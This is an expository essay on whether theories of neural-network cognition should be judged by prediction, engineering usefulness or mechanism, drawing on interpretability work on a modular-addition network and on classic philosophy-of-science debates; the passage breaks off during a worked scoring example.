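# Prediction, engineering or mechanism: how to judge a theory of machine cognition

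## What a theory of machine cognition claims, and three ways to test it

A theory of machine cognition is a general account of how an artificial system comes to behave as it does. Programmers can usually explain ordinary software by pointing to the instructions they wrote, but a neural network gets its abilities from a training process that its developers design. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. Researchers have proposed several kinds of theory, but they disagree about what would show that one is right. Some require a theory to predict what the system does, or to let someone build or control something. Others say it must also identify the parts and causal steps that produce the behaviour.

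### Weights, activations and three kinds of theory

A neural network consists of simple units connected to each other. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and the weights normally stay fixed afterwards. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while it processes an input, so activations change from one input to the next. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network with billions of weights, and its basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

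Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network. They think networks are hard to understand because of their complexity rather than because their workings are hidden. But recording these numbers requires a copy of the network. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the companies behind many leading systems keep the weights to themselves, which often leaves outsiders with only behaviour to study.

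One kind of theory credits the system with beliefs and goals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, represent a model's belief about a yes-or-no question as one hidden number between 0 and 1. In one setting, they give a language model a patient's details and ask for 16 outputs, some of them probability judgments and others decisions about testing for chronic kidney disease. They infer the hidden number from some of the answers and check whether it predicts the others. Their account does not refer to the model's weights or activations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, add goals and personality traits, and attribute them to the Assistant, a character that a language model learns to play, rather than to the network as a whole.

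Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, produces another kind of theory, which describes internal parts and what each computes. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies which parts of a small network that adds numbers encode the two inputs, which combine them and which turn the result into an answer.

A theory can also be about training itself. Simon and colleagues hope for a "learning mechanics", a body of mathematical laws about how training proceeds and what it produces. One result they cite concerns the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the network at each step. Under one way of scaling a network's settings, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the network gets wider, so engineers can find it on a small network and then use it on a large one. This law doesn't explain how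 the network does arithmetic.

### Marr's three levels

All of these theories could be true of one network at the same time. A scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr helps to show how. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any machine that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what the register computes and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill: the order of the goods makes no difference, buying nothing costs nothing, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and how the numbers it uses are written. Most registers use decimal digits, start from the right and carry, though binary digits would work as well. The implementation level covers the physical parts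 that carry out the procedure, such as wheels or transistors. A child who adds on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register in a different material. Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. We can know that a device adds without knowing how it adds, and much of the dispute over theories of machine cognition is about that gap.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. At the computational level, they start from the training task. A system that has learned to predict text should do better when the correct answer is common text than when it is rare, even in tasks where frequency ought not to matter. Researchers could make this prediction without looking inside the model, and experiments on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, supported it. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time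 when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

A belief theory is closest to Marr's computational level, since it describes what the system works out but not how. Nanda and colleagues try to identify the algorithm and the weights and units that carry it out. Laws of training fit Marr's levels less well, because his questions concern a finished device, such as a cash register, that does not learn.

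### The three tests

The predictive test judges a theory by whether it correctly predicts what the system will do in cases not used to build the theory. The cases must be new because a flexible enough theory can fit any record of past behaviour. Smolin and Wilder concede that their single hidden number could in principle encode any behaviour if the rules for turning it into answers were complicated enough. They therefore allow only simple rules (in a two-way choice, a stronger belief must push the model steadily towards the same option), and they score the theory on cases and answers they held back.

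A theory passes the engineering test if it lets someone build, change or control a system better than they could without it. Marr applied a version of this test to the neuroscience of his day, writing that if neuroscientists really knew the answers, "we should be able to program them on a computer". He argued that finding a cell that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view would show that the cell exists, but not how to build one from simpler cells.

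A theory passes the mechanism test if the parts and causal steps it names are the ones the system uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) follow the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. Researchers typically apply the test by intervention, in which they change one part of the system, let the rest run, and observe what happens to the output.

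People combine these tests in different ways. In his 1913 behaviourist manifesto, John Watson gave psychology the goal of "prediction and control of behavior" (Konigsberg 2026, *Beyond Behavior*), which combines the predictive and engineering tests but leaves out mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. Their definition includes mechanism, but the value of knowing the mechanisms depends on what people can do with that knowledge.

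### A network that adds modulo 113

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied is small enough to show where the tests give different results. It does addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. The sum of 100 and 50 is 37, because 150 is one full turn of the clock plus 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. They used a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in large language models, with 512 units in its main processing block. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

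Suppose an investigator receives the finished network and finds that it gives the right answer for every pair. At least three theories are consistent with this result.

- The network stores a table of answers and looks them up. The table has to be a full one, with all 12,769 entries. Memory of the training pairs alone would leave the network guessing on about 8,940 others, so a defender of this theory owes some account of how training filled in entries that it never supplied.
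- The network carries out ordinary addition, much as a schoolchild would, and takes away 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more.
- The network uses rotations. It converts each number into an angle, turns a pointer through one angle and then through the other, and reads off where the pointer stops. It may run several pointers at once, geared to different speeds.

In Marr's terms, these theories agree at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. They predict the same output for every input, so no number of correct predictions about outputs can distinguish them.

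These explanations predict different results when somebody changes an internal part of the network. If the network does ordinary addition, some part of it subtracts 113 when the total is 113 or more. Disabling that part should spoil the answers for the 6,328 pairs with such totals and leave the other 6,441 unchanged. If the network uses rotations, there is no such part, because a pointer that passes the top of the dial is already back among the small numbers. If the network uses a table with a separate place for each entry, damage to one place should spoil only one answer.

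Another intervention, deleting frequencies, tests directly for the rotations. As an input number increases from 0 to 112, a turning pointer produces activations that rise and fall in a regular wave, whose frequency depends on how far the pointer turns each time the input increases by one. If the network uses rotations, deleting a frequency it relies on should badly hurt its performance. Nanda and colleagues expected a memorised solution to be spread over many frequencies, so losing a few would leave it mostly unaffected. From this and other checks, they concluded that their network uses rotations.

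These forecasts depend on details that the one-line versions of the theories leave out. For example, a table could be encoded so that damage to one place would blur a thousand entries. A theory that proposed such a table would have to specify the encoding before anyone could test it by intervention.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports a successful replication, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still treats the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. However, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers have found that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. Knowing what a network computes is therefore not enough to establish how it does so.

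### "Only if it predicts" and "if it predicts"

Someone who ties a theory's validity to prediction may mean that prediction is necessary or that it is sufficient. On the first reading, "a theory is validated only if it predicts", so failure to predict rules a theory out, but a theory that predicts successfully may still be wrong. On the second, "a theory is validated if it predicts", so successful prediction is enough to validate it.

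The table theory of the adding network is a counterexample to the sufficient condition, at least if prediction means predicting answers. It gives the correct output for all 12,769 pairs, but the evidence from Nanda and colleagues indicates that it misdescribes the network. It does not count against the necessary condition, because the theory they accept also predicts every answer. To refute "only if it predicts", a critic would need a theory that people have good reason to accept even though it does not predict.

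Grokking is a model's late jump during training from memorised answers to general ones. Nanda and colleagues could describe the finished mechanism and follow its gradual growth, but they acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Their theory can't predict that timing but correctly predicts many other things, including what happens when they delete a frequency. Anyone who requires a theory to make predictions therefore has to specify which ones.

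Arguments about machine intelligence have the same structure. Konigsberg reads Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game as a sufficient condition for thinking, so that a machine counts as thinking if a questioner cannot tell it from a person in conversation. The philosopher Ned Block replied in 1981 that an enormous lookup table could in principle pass. His example counts against Turing's criterion as Konigsberg reads it, but not against the view that good conversation is a minimum requirement and further evidence is needed.

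### What a theory is for, and what counts as evidence for it

Disputes about prediction also confuse a theory's aim with the evidence for it. People may want a theory to give them forecasts, control, or a true description of the mechanism. The evidence is whatever gives them reason to think the theory true. Someone who wants to describe the mechanism can rely on behaviour as evidence. Marr did so when he studied how the brain recovers depth from the two eyes' images. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm, and they gave it up as an account of the brain mainly because of experiments on what people see, rather than recordings from nerve cells. Such experiments can discriminate between algorithms because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under extreme conditions. Williams and colleagues urge researchers who study neural networks to use the same approach, looking for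 each procedure's characteristic errors in odd and difficult cases.

Conversely, a company that only wants to predict its model's behavior reliably may still have reason to study the model's internal parts, if knowing about them helps with situations nobody has tried yet. Sharkey and colleagues list prediction in unseen situations among the practical goals of their field.

Smolin and Wilder want to find out whether attributing beliefs to a language model predicts what it does. They cite interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its actions well enough, but they set aside whether that view is right about the nature of belief. An interpretationist would conclude from a positive result that the model has beliefs, while others could accept the predictions and leave that question open.

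Even an instrumentalist, who treats theories as tools for predicting observations, has some reason to care about the difference between a table and a set of rotations in a neural network. Anyone who has the weights can record the network's activations and the effects of interventions, and these are observations too. A theory that predicts every answer correctly but gets the effects of interventions wrong therefore accounts for only part of what can be observed.

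## The argument that a theory must predict

The demand that a theory predict comes from the philosophy of science. Philosophers and scientists applied it to physics, economics and biology long before anyone applied it to neural networks, and they found most of its difficulties in those three fields.

1. People have good reason to accept a theory only if it has passed a test that it could have failed.
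2. A theory can fail a test only if it has consequences that people can compare with what they observe.
3. Observations that went into building a theory do not test it, because its author could adjust it until it fitted them.
4. So people have good reason to accept a theory only if it correctly predicts observations that did not go into building it.
5. A theory that correctly predicts every observation in its field has nothing further to get right.
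6. So correct prediction of those observations is also enough to justify accepting the theory.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that prediction is necessary. The argument that it is sufficient also needs premise 5, which is a much larger claim. A person can accept step 4 and reject everything after it, and the best-known defenders of prediction disagree about whether premise 5 is true.

### Theories as tools: Duhem and Friedman

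In an influential 1906 argument, the French physicist Pierre Duhem held that a physical theory is a system of mathematical propositions, derived from a few principles, whose purpose is to represent experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. He did not think a theory should try to explain, which for him meant stripping away appearances to show the reality behind them. Physicists who attempted this, he thought, would need a metaphysical doctrine about what the world ultimately consists of, and would inherit metaphysicians' endless disputes. The available doctrines were also not detailed enough to yield the laws of physics.

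This is a form of instrumentalism. Some later instrumentalists went further and held that words for unobservable things have no meaning of their own. On this view, a sentence about electrons, taken literally, is neither true nor false, but one could reinterpret it as a sentence about white streaks in a cloud chamber, a device that makes particle tracks visible.

The economist Milton Friedman defended a similar view of economics in 1953. Critics had complained that economic theories rest on plainly false assumptions, such as that a business calculates the cost and revenue of each extra unit it sells. Friedman replied that assumptions are never realistic, and that what matters is whether they are good enough approximations for the purpose at hand. He argued that the only way to find out is to check the theory's predictions.

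Friedman's main example is the law of falling bodies, *s* = ½*gt*², where *s* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* about 32 feet per second per second. The formula predicts that a compact ball dropped from a 64-foot roof will land after two seconds, and it very nearly does. Textbooks often describe the formula as assuming a vacuum, although air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thought it pointless to ask on its own whether 15 is close enough to zero, because it is close enough for the ball but not for a feather. The formula also fails badly for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air there is thinner and so closer to a vacuum.

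A critic can answer that someone who understands air resistance knows in advance that the formula will fail for the feather and the high-altitude ball, whereas someone who has only the formula finds out when it fails. Friedman acknowledged that physicists have a more general theory covering such cases. He would add that they accept it because it predicts well, and that using it may take more effort than its accuracy justifies.

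Friedman also limited the predictions that count to the class of phenomena a theory is designed to explain. His example was the theory that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. Friedman didn't count the player's inability to do the mathematics against the theory, because it is meant to predict only his shots. By the same reasoning, an investigator who only wants to predict the answers of the network that adds modulo 113 can ignore whether it really uses rotations.

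But Friedman's own discussion shows that an assumption can easily lose that exemption. An economist may predict how firms set prices by assuming that they seek monopoly power. A prosecutor who suspects a conspiracy starts from the prices and has to predict what the firms' letters and memoranda will contain. Friedman accepted that assumptions and predictions can change places, and that success at one kind of prediction does not guarantee success at the other. Similarly, the rotations are an assumption for someone who forecasts the network's sums, but someone about to delete a frequency from the network uses them to make a prediction that may turn out wrong.

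### Explanation as prediction after the fact

Duhem gave up explanation to keep physics free of metaphysics. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, retained explanation by defining it in terms of logic and general laws, and set four conditions that a sound explanation must meet.

- The description of the event must follow logically from the explanation.
- The deduction must require at least one general law.
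- The explanation must have consequences that someone could, at least in principle, test by experiment or observation.
- The statements in it must be true.

Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands, leaving more room inside, and the level falls. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass did, so the level rises. Particular facts about the thermometer and the water, together with laws about how glass and mercury respond to heat, entail both the drop and the rise.

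Anyone who knew those facts and laws beforehand could have used the same deduction to predict what the mercury would do. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in whether people make the deduction before or after they know of the event. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. By its standard, the explanation "the car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

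This requirement differs from step 4 of the argument. An explanation need not have predicted anything in advance, but it must have been able to predict the very event it explains. Hempel and Oppenheim also did not accept premise 5, because their last condition rules out any explanation that rests on false laws, however well it predicts.

In their 1948 paper, Hempel and Oppenheim valued explanation for its "potential predictive force", which lets people anticipate events and to some extent control them. Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, notes that Hempel left this passage out when he reprinted the paper in 1965, after a decade in which philosophers had turned away from prediction. But the title essay of the 1965 volume, *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, still opens with the human need to foresee and control changes in the environment.

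### Belief only in what people can observe

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) proposes constructive empiricism, a more cautious alternative to scientific realism. He agreed with realists that a sentence about electrons means what it appears to mean and is either true or false. But he held that science aims only at empirical adequacy. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, even if what it implies about unobservable things is false. On his view, accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate.

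An empirically adequate theory must be correct about all observable events, including future ones and those that nobody ever checks, so no record of successful predictions can establish empirical adequacy with certainty. A theory of a neural network must also be correct about the observable effects of interventions.

Van Fraassen's position comes close to premise 5, because he held that a theory meets the aim of science if it is right about everything observable. He thought scientists could accept such a theory while remaining undecided about whether its claims about unobservable things are true.

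### Correct predictions that do not explain

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. The pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines together explain the shadow's length. The same law also lets us deduce the pole's height from the sun's angle and the length of the shadow. This second deduction meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high, which is due to the plans of the people who put it up. Since both deductions have the same logical form but only the first explains its conclusion, explanation must require more than that form.

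Douglas gives the similar case of a barometer. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, and one can deduce the rain from the reading and a generalisation that links them, but the reading is a very poor explanation of the rain. Both result from changes in the atmosphere, and pumping the air out of a sealed chamber with the barometer inside would make it fall without affecting the weather.

A defender of Hempel and Oppenheim might reply that the link between barometers and rain isn't a genuine law. That reply needs an account of what makes a generalisation a law, which philosophers have struggled to supply, and it wouldn't help with the flagpole, where the same law lets us calculate the shadow from the pole or the pole from the shadow. A more promising reply is to widen the range of predictions a theory must make. If someone saws two metres off the pole, the shadow gets shorter, but if someone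 cuts off the shadow with a wall, the pole stays the same height. Anyone who thought that shadows determine the heights of poles would get the second case wrong. But these are predictions about interventions, which are where causal accounts of explanation start, so a defender who relies on them has brought in part of the mechanism test.

Ptolemaic astronomy is a different kind of counterexample, because the theory is false. In the second century AD, Ptolemy described each planet as moving on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels on a larger circle around the Earth. Astronomers used versions of his model to predict the positions of planets for about 1,400 years. The sun-centred model that Copernicus published in 1543 did not predict them much better.

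The two systems did predict different phases for Venus, which nobody could yet see. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays on the near side of the sun, so an observer on Earth should never see its disc almost fully lit. Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the moon does. This counted heavily against Ptolemy's system, but it did not establish that the Earth moves. Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth, and his system predicts the same phases as Copernicus's.

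These examples count against the claim that prediction is sufficient, at least where the predictions cover one narrow kind of observation, but not against the "only if" claim that prediction is necessary. An instrumentalist can even welcome them, since the barometer is useful to a sailor who wants to know whether to expect rain, and Ptolemy's tables were useful to anyone who wanted to know where Mars would be. The instrumentalist will ask what else a theory is supposed to do, and realists will answer that question differently.

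### Explaining what nobody could have predicted

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued against the requirement with an example from biology, which Leconte summarises in *The predictive capacity of biological theories*. Natural selection works through fitness, which depends on how an organism is suited to its environment. Biologists cannot predict how environments will change, so they cannot predict which organisms will leave descendants. But once a lineage has flourished or died out, they can explain why. The biologist Ernst Mayr agreed in 1961, and asked who would have guessed from the reptiles of the Permian period that most of the flourishing groups would die out and that one of the least distinguished branches would give rise to the mammals.

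Scriven's other example is a mayor who develops paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. Only a small proportion of them get it, so the best forecast for any such patient is that he won't, yet the syphilis seems to explain why the mayor fell ill. Douglas lists a related objection from N. R. Hanson, who argued that quantum mechanics explains single events that, by its own logic, no one can predict.

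Hempel and Oppenheim could have replied that such explanations are incomplete. Some further condition presumably separates the patients who develop paresis from those who don't, and doctors who knew it could predict the disease. This reply is plausible for the mayor but less so for quantum mechanics, where on the standard interpretation there is no further condition to find. It also implies that a great many explanations in history, medicine and biology are incomplete.

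Other writers answer that evolutionary theory predicts more than Scriven allowed. Leconte cites experiments in which biologists kept populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for two decades, or about 30,000 generations. The populations had the same ancestors and faced the same selective pressure, and they evolved in parallel in both their genes and their visible traits. Winther (2009), in *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory*, counts such parallel change among the theory's predictive successes, along with the origin of complex cells when one cell came to live inside another.

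Leconte thinks both sides view prediction too narrowly, as deduction from the laws of a single theory. He describes how the biologists Virginie Orgogozo and David Stern predicted where in the genome evolutionary changes are likely to occur without needing a law of evolution. They collected published cases in which researchers had traced a change in an organism to a particular mutation, and combined statistics on these cases with knowledge of how embryos develop.

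These successes do not restore the symmetry thesis. A biologist who can predict parallel changes in bacteria still could not have predicted the mammals, so an explanation can account for an event that it could not have been used to predict. But the replies do show that Scriven's example does not refute a weaker version of "only if", which requires a theory to predict something but not the particular event it explains.

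### Prediction as a check on explanations

Douglas defends a version of that weaker requirement. In her view, scientists need explanations because the world is too complicated to think through without help. An explanation organises what they know and so leads them to new predictions, which they can then use to check the explanation. It need not have been able to predict the event it explains.

Evolutionary theory does well on this account. It implies that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, and it has consequences for how similar the genes of different species should be. Douglas counts a claim about the past as a prediction if the person making it does not yet know whether it is true, so claims about what an unexcavated rock layer contains qualify.

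Douglas's reason for wanting a check draws on the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argued in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to accuracy because hindsight and overconfidence can produce it. Once people know how something turned out, they settle on a story they might never have constructed beforehand. Rudyard Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots is a causal story, but Douglas observes that it gives no usable guidance about any other animal.

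A failed prediction rarely identifies what is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, they kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but this time the laws had to change. Douglas argues that explanations are also useful here, because they show investigators which assumptions they could revise.

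However, an explanation can meet her requirement trivially. Kipling's story implies that leopards will go on having spots. That prediction is true, but it does not support the story, because every rival account implies it too. A prediction tests an explanation only if its rivals do not share it. Douglas makes a similar point when she urges scientists with competing explanations to look for predictions on which the explanations differ.

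Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, raises a more serious objection. She argues that scientists who study particular past events often accept a hypothesis without any successful prediction and rarely reject one because a prediction failed. Their predictions are typically too vague to justify either decision. Douglas's broad definition reduces the conflict, since finding a trace of the past where someone said to look would count as a successful prediction, but it does not make the predictions less vague. Both could be right, because Cleland describes what scientists do and Douglas proposes a standard. Douglas would then have to regard some widely accepted historical hypotheses as less secure than their supporters believe.

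Nanda and colleagues' account of the adding network meets Douglas's version of "only if" more easily than Hempel and Oppenheim's, because it makes predictions that can be checked but doesn't predict when grokking will happen.

### New facts and known facts

Under premise 3, the observations used to build a theory do not count as evidence for it. The usual defence is that a theory can fit them too easily. A formula with six adjustable numbers can fit any six measurements exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the formula will correctly predict a seventh. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known facts "accommodation".

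The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that prediction has an advantage because scientists who don't know the result can't fudge a theory to fit it. A scientist who knows the result in advance may bend the theory to reach it, perhaps without noticing, and leave it less consistent or less clear. Douglas finds this argument persuasive. The answers that Smolin and Wilder held back also guard against fudging.

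Others deny that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. Robin Collins argued in 1994 that evidence supports a theory through the relation between the two, which is the same in either order. Roger White defended the advantage of prediction in 2003. Collins's position is strongest when everyone can inspect the theory and see that it is simple and contains no special adjustments. When they can't, a successful prediction gives them some assurance that nobody adjusted the theory to fit the evidence.

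John Worrall, as Leconte reports, holds that a fact's value as a test of a theory depends on whether the scientist used it to construct the theory, and in particular to set its adjustable numbers, rather than on when the fact became known. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so an investigator with six measurements needs only two of them to fix it. If the other four also lie on the line, it has passed a real test, even though the investigator had all six from the start. Mercury's orbit is a famous example. By 1915 astronomers had known for decades that it shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's laws allow. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave that figure, and it had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to obtain it.

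Worrall's rule can be hard to apply because it depends on how a theory came about. Karl Popper suspected that Darwin had introduced sexual selection partly to save natural selection from the peacock's tail, which seems to be a burden to its owner. Leconte replies that sexual selection would lead people to expect traits that help only in mating, even if they had never heard of peacocks. But Darwin did know about peacocks, and establishing how far the tail shaped his theory requires historical research.

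If Worrall is right, premise 3 should be limited to observations used to choose or adjust the theory. The "only if" condition then requires a theory to get right some facts it was not built to fit, and these may include facts already known.

### Would success be a miracle?

So far the case for "if" has rested on premise 5, which realists reject. But some realists have their own reason to take successful prediction as a sign of truth. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) sets out the reasoning before attacking it. If theories are approximately true, and the things they name exist, they will usually succeed. Scientific theories do succeed, so they are probably approximately true, and the things they name probably exist. This is an inference to the best explanation,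 in which truth explains success.

Van Fraassen offered a different explanation, modelled on natural selection. Scientists discard theories that fail, so those still in use are bound to be successful, just as surviving animals are bound to be fairly good at surviving. Realists answer that this explains why current theories fit the observations scientists have already tested them against, but not why a theory should go on to predict a new kind of observation. Van Fraassen replied that the surviving theories capture actual regularities in nature, and he saw no need to add that their account of unobservable things is true.

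Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the argument does not account for how many false theories there are. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 10 are true. All 10 make correct predictions, and so do 99 of the 990 false ones. Although only one in ten false theories succeeds, just 10 of the 109 successful theories, about 9%, are true. If the predictions were so precise and surprising that only one false theory succeeded, 10 of the 11 successful theories, about 91%, would be true. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how difficult the predictions are and what proportion of the candidate theories are true, and nobody knows that proportion.

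### Laudan's list

Laudan defined success generously, counting any theory that made substantially correct predictions, led to effective interventions or passed a range of standard tests. He then listed past theories that had succeeded in this sense even though the things they named do not exist. Stathis Psillos, a philosopher who defends realism, reproduces most of the list. It includes the crystalline spheres that carried the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy, the humours of early medicine and the vital force of physiology. It also includes three examples from chemistry and physics: phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off; caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat; and the optical ether, a medium for waves of light. Laudan said he could extend the list *ad nauseam*.

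Realists can remove some entries from Laudan's list by setting a stricter standard than he did and counting only precise predictions of new facts. That excludes the humours, but the ether is harder to dismiss. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition in Paris. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, deduced from it that a bright spot should appear in the centre of the shadow of a small disc, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel and his successors understood light as a vibration of the ether, but physicists no longer believe in it.

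Many realists now claim only that the parts of a theory responsible for its success are likely to be true. They say that Fresnel's mathematics of waves produced his theory's success and survives in later physics, while the ether contributed nothing to that success. This is a reasonable account of the case, but physicists of Fresnel's time could not easily have separated the two, since many of them thought that a wave needed a medium. If scientists can identify the unnecessary parts of a theory only after a better one has replaced it, the realist's claim is little help in deciding which parts of a present theory to believe. Kyle Stanford (2003) judged that the leading realist replies of this kind had won only "Pyrrhic victories".

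The list is an argument against "if", the claim that successful prediction establishes truth, but not against "only if", the requirement that a theory succeed. Laudan also gave examples of the opposite kind, which do bear on "only if". Eighteenth-century chemists had an atomic theory so unsuccessful that most of them abandoned it. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was strikingly unsuccessful for some thirty years, until geologists heavily modified and adopted it in the 1960s and 1970s. Both theories were about things that exist, though much of what their supporters believed about those things was false.

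If "only if" means that a theory without predictive success must be wrong about what exists, these cases refute it. But step 4 is about when people have good reason to accept a theory, and the cases don't refute that claim. Geologists who rejected Wegener's theory in the 1930s may have been right to wait for better evidence, even though the continents were moving.

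## Perfect predictors that explain nothing

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can predict what it will do with an input by running a copy on another computer. If the network makes random choices, the copy must use the same random numbers. The copy predicts correctly on every input, including new ones, but having it doesn't tell anyone more about how the network works.

This is a problem for premise 5, the claim that a theory which predicts every observation in its field has nothing further to get right. If accuracy is the only criterion, the copy scores perfectly for every network, and a theory about rotations or beliefs can at best match it. A copy doesn't seem to be a theory, because a theory is an account of a thing and a copy is another instance of that thing. But anyone who rejects the copy for this reason is judging it by something other than its predictions. A defender of the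 predictive test has to ask for predictions that a copy can't supply, or can supply only with great difficulty.

### Conditions that a copy might fail

Perhaps a theory should also have to predict the effects of interventions. This condition excludes a table of the adding network's answers but not a copy of the network, because an investigator can predict the effect of deleting a frequency by deleting it from the copy and observing the result.

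Another condition is that the theory must predict what a network will do before anyone trains it, when there is no finished network to copy. A developer who has the data, the settings and the random starting weights can meet this condition without understanding the network, by training it once and using the result to predict an identical second run. This takes far more computation than running a finished network.

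The rehearsal and the copy both take as much computation as the thing they predict. That suggests counting a prediction in a theory's favour only if it takes less computation than running the system, or than training it. But this condition alone is too easy to meet. A pocket calculator predicts every answer of the adding network in a few steps, while the network needs many thousands of multiplications. Someone using the calculator learns what the network computes, which is Marr's computational level, but nothing about how the network computes it.

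Combining the conditions works better because it rules out both the calculator, which can't predict what happens when someone deletes a frequency, and the copy, which takes too much computation. But a small network trained to imitate the large one, including its behavior when damaged, might still meet all the conditions.

The calculator also can't show that the network agrees with it. The investigator established that by running the network on all 12,769 pairs, so the calculator's quick predictions rely on a check that took much more computation.

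### Scoring an explanation by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network gets at least a certain share of its inputs right. They measure how close this guaranteed share is to the true accuracy and how much computation it takes to check the proof. Running the network on every possible input, as someone with a copy of it would do, gives the exact accuracy but the longest proof. Proving only that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation, but the guarantee is useless.

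A good explanation lets the prover skip cases. Where the explanation has gaps, the prover has to assume that the network's parts behave in the most damaging way possible, which lowers the guarantee.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million such sequences, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average. The explanation of how they do this is short. A transformer component called attention sets how much each input item contributes to the result. In these networks, attention to a number is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and the network copies whatever it attends to into its answer. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to varying degrees, including the following.

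| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into three pathways, which makes it enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The whole explanation, without one mathematical trick for adding up worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

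A little understanding of the network's structure reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Reducing the work another sixteenfold lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points. The last two rows use the same explanation but have different scores, so the score depends partly on the prover's ingenuity. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the quality of the explanation also matters. Among proofs of one type, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely, although even in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading mechanistic explanations from any source on both accuracy and simplicity.

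The same scoring is easy to sketch for the network that adds modulo 113. The network gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. To prove that it is always right, a prover has to show that the right answer outscores all 112 wrong ones for each of 12,769 input pairs, a total of 1,430,128 comparisons. The table theory doesn't shorten this proof, because its entries have no connection with one another. A prover who has checked that 100 and 50 give 37 still has to check 100 and 51 separately.

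Now suppose the network uses rotations, and each pointer adds to a candidate's score the cosine of the angle between where the pointer stops and the candidate's place on the dial. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the angle grows. A candidate's score then depends only on how far it is from the right answer, so comparing the right answer with the 112 wrong ones once covers every pair of inputs. With a single pointer that makes one turn in 113 steps, the right answer scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score 0.9985. Adding a second pointer that turns 15 times as fast raises the right answer's score to 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 7 or 8, score about 1.83.

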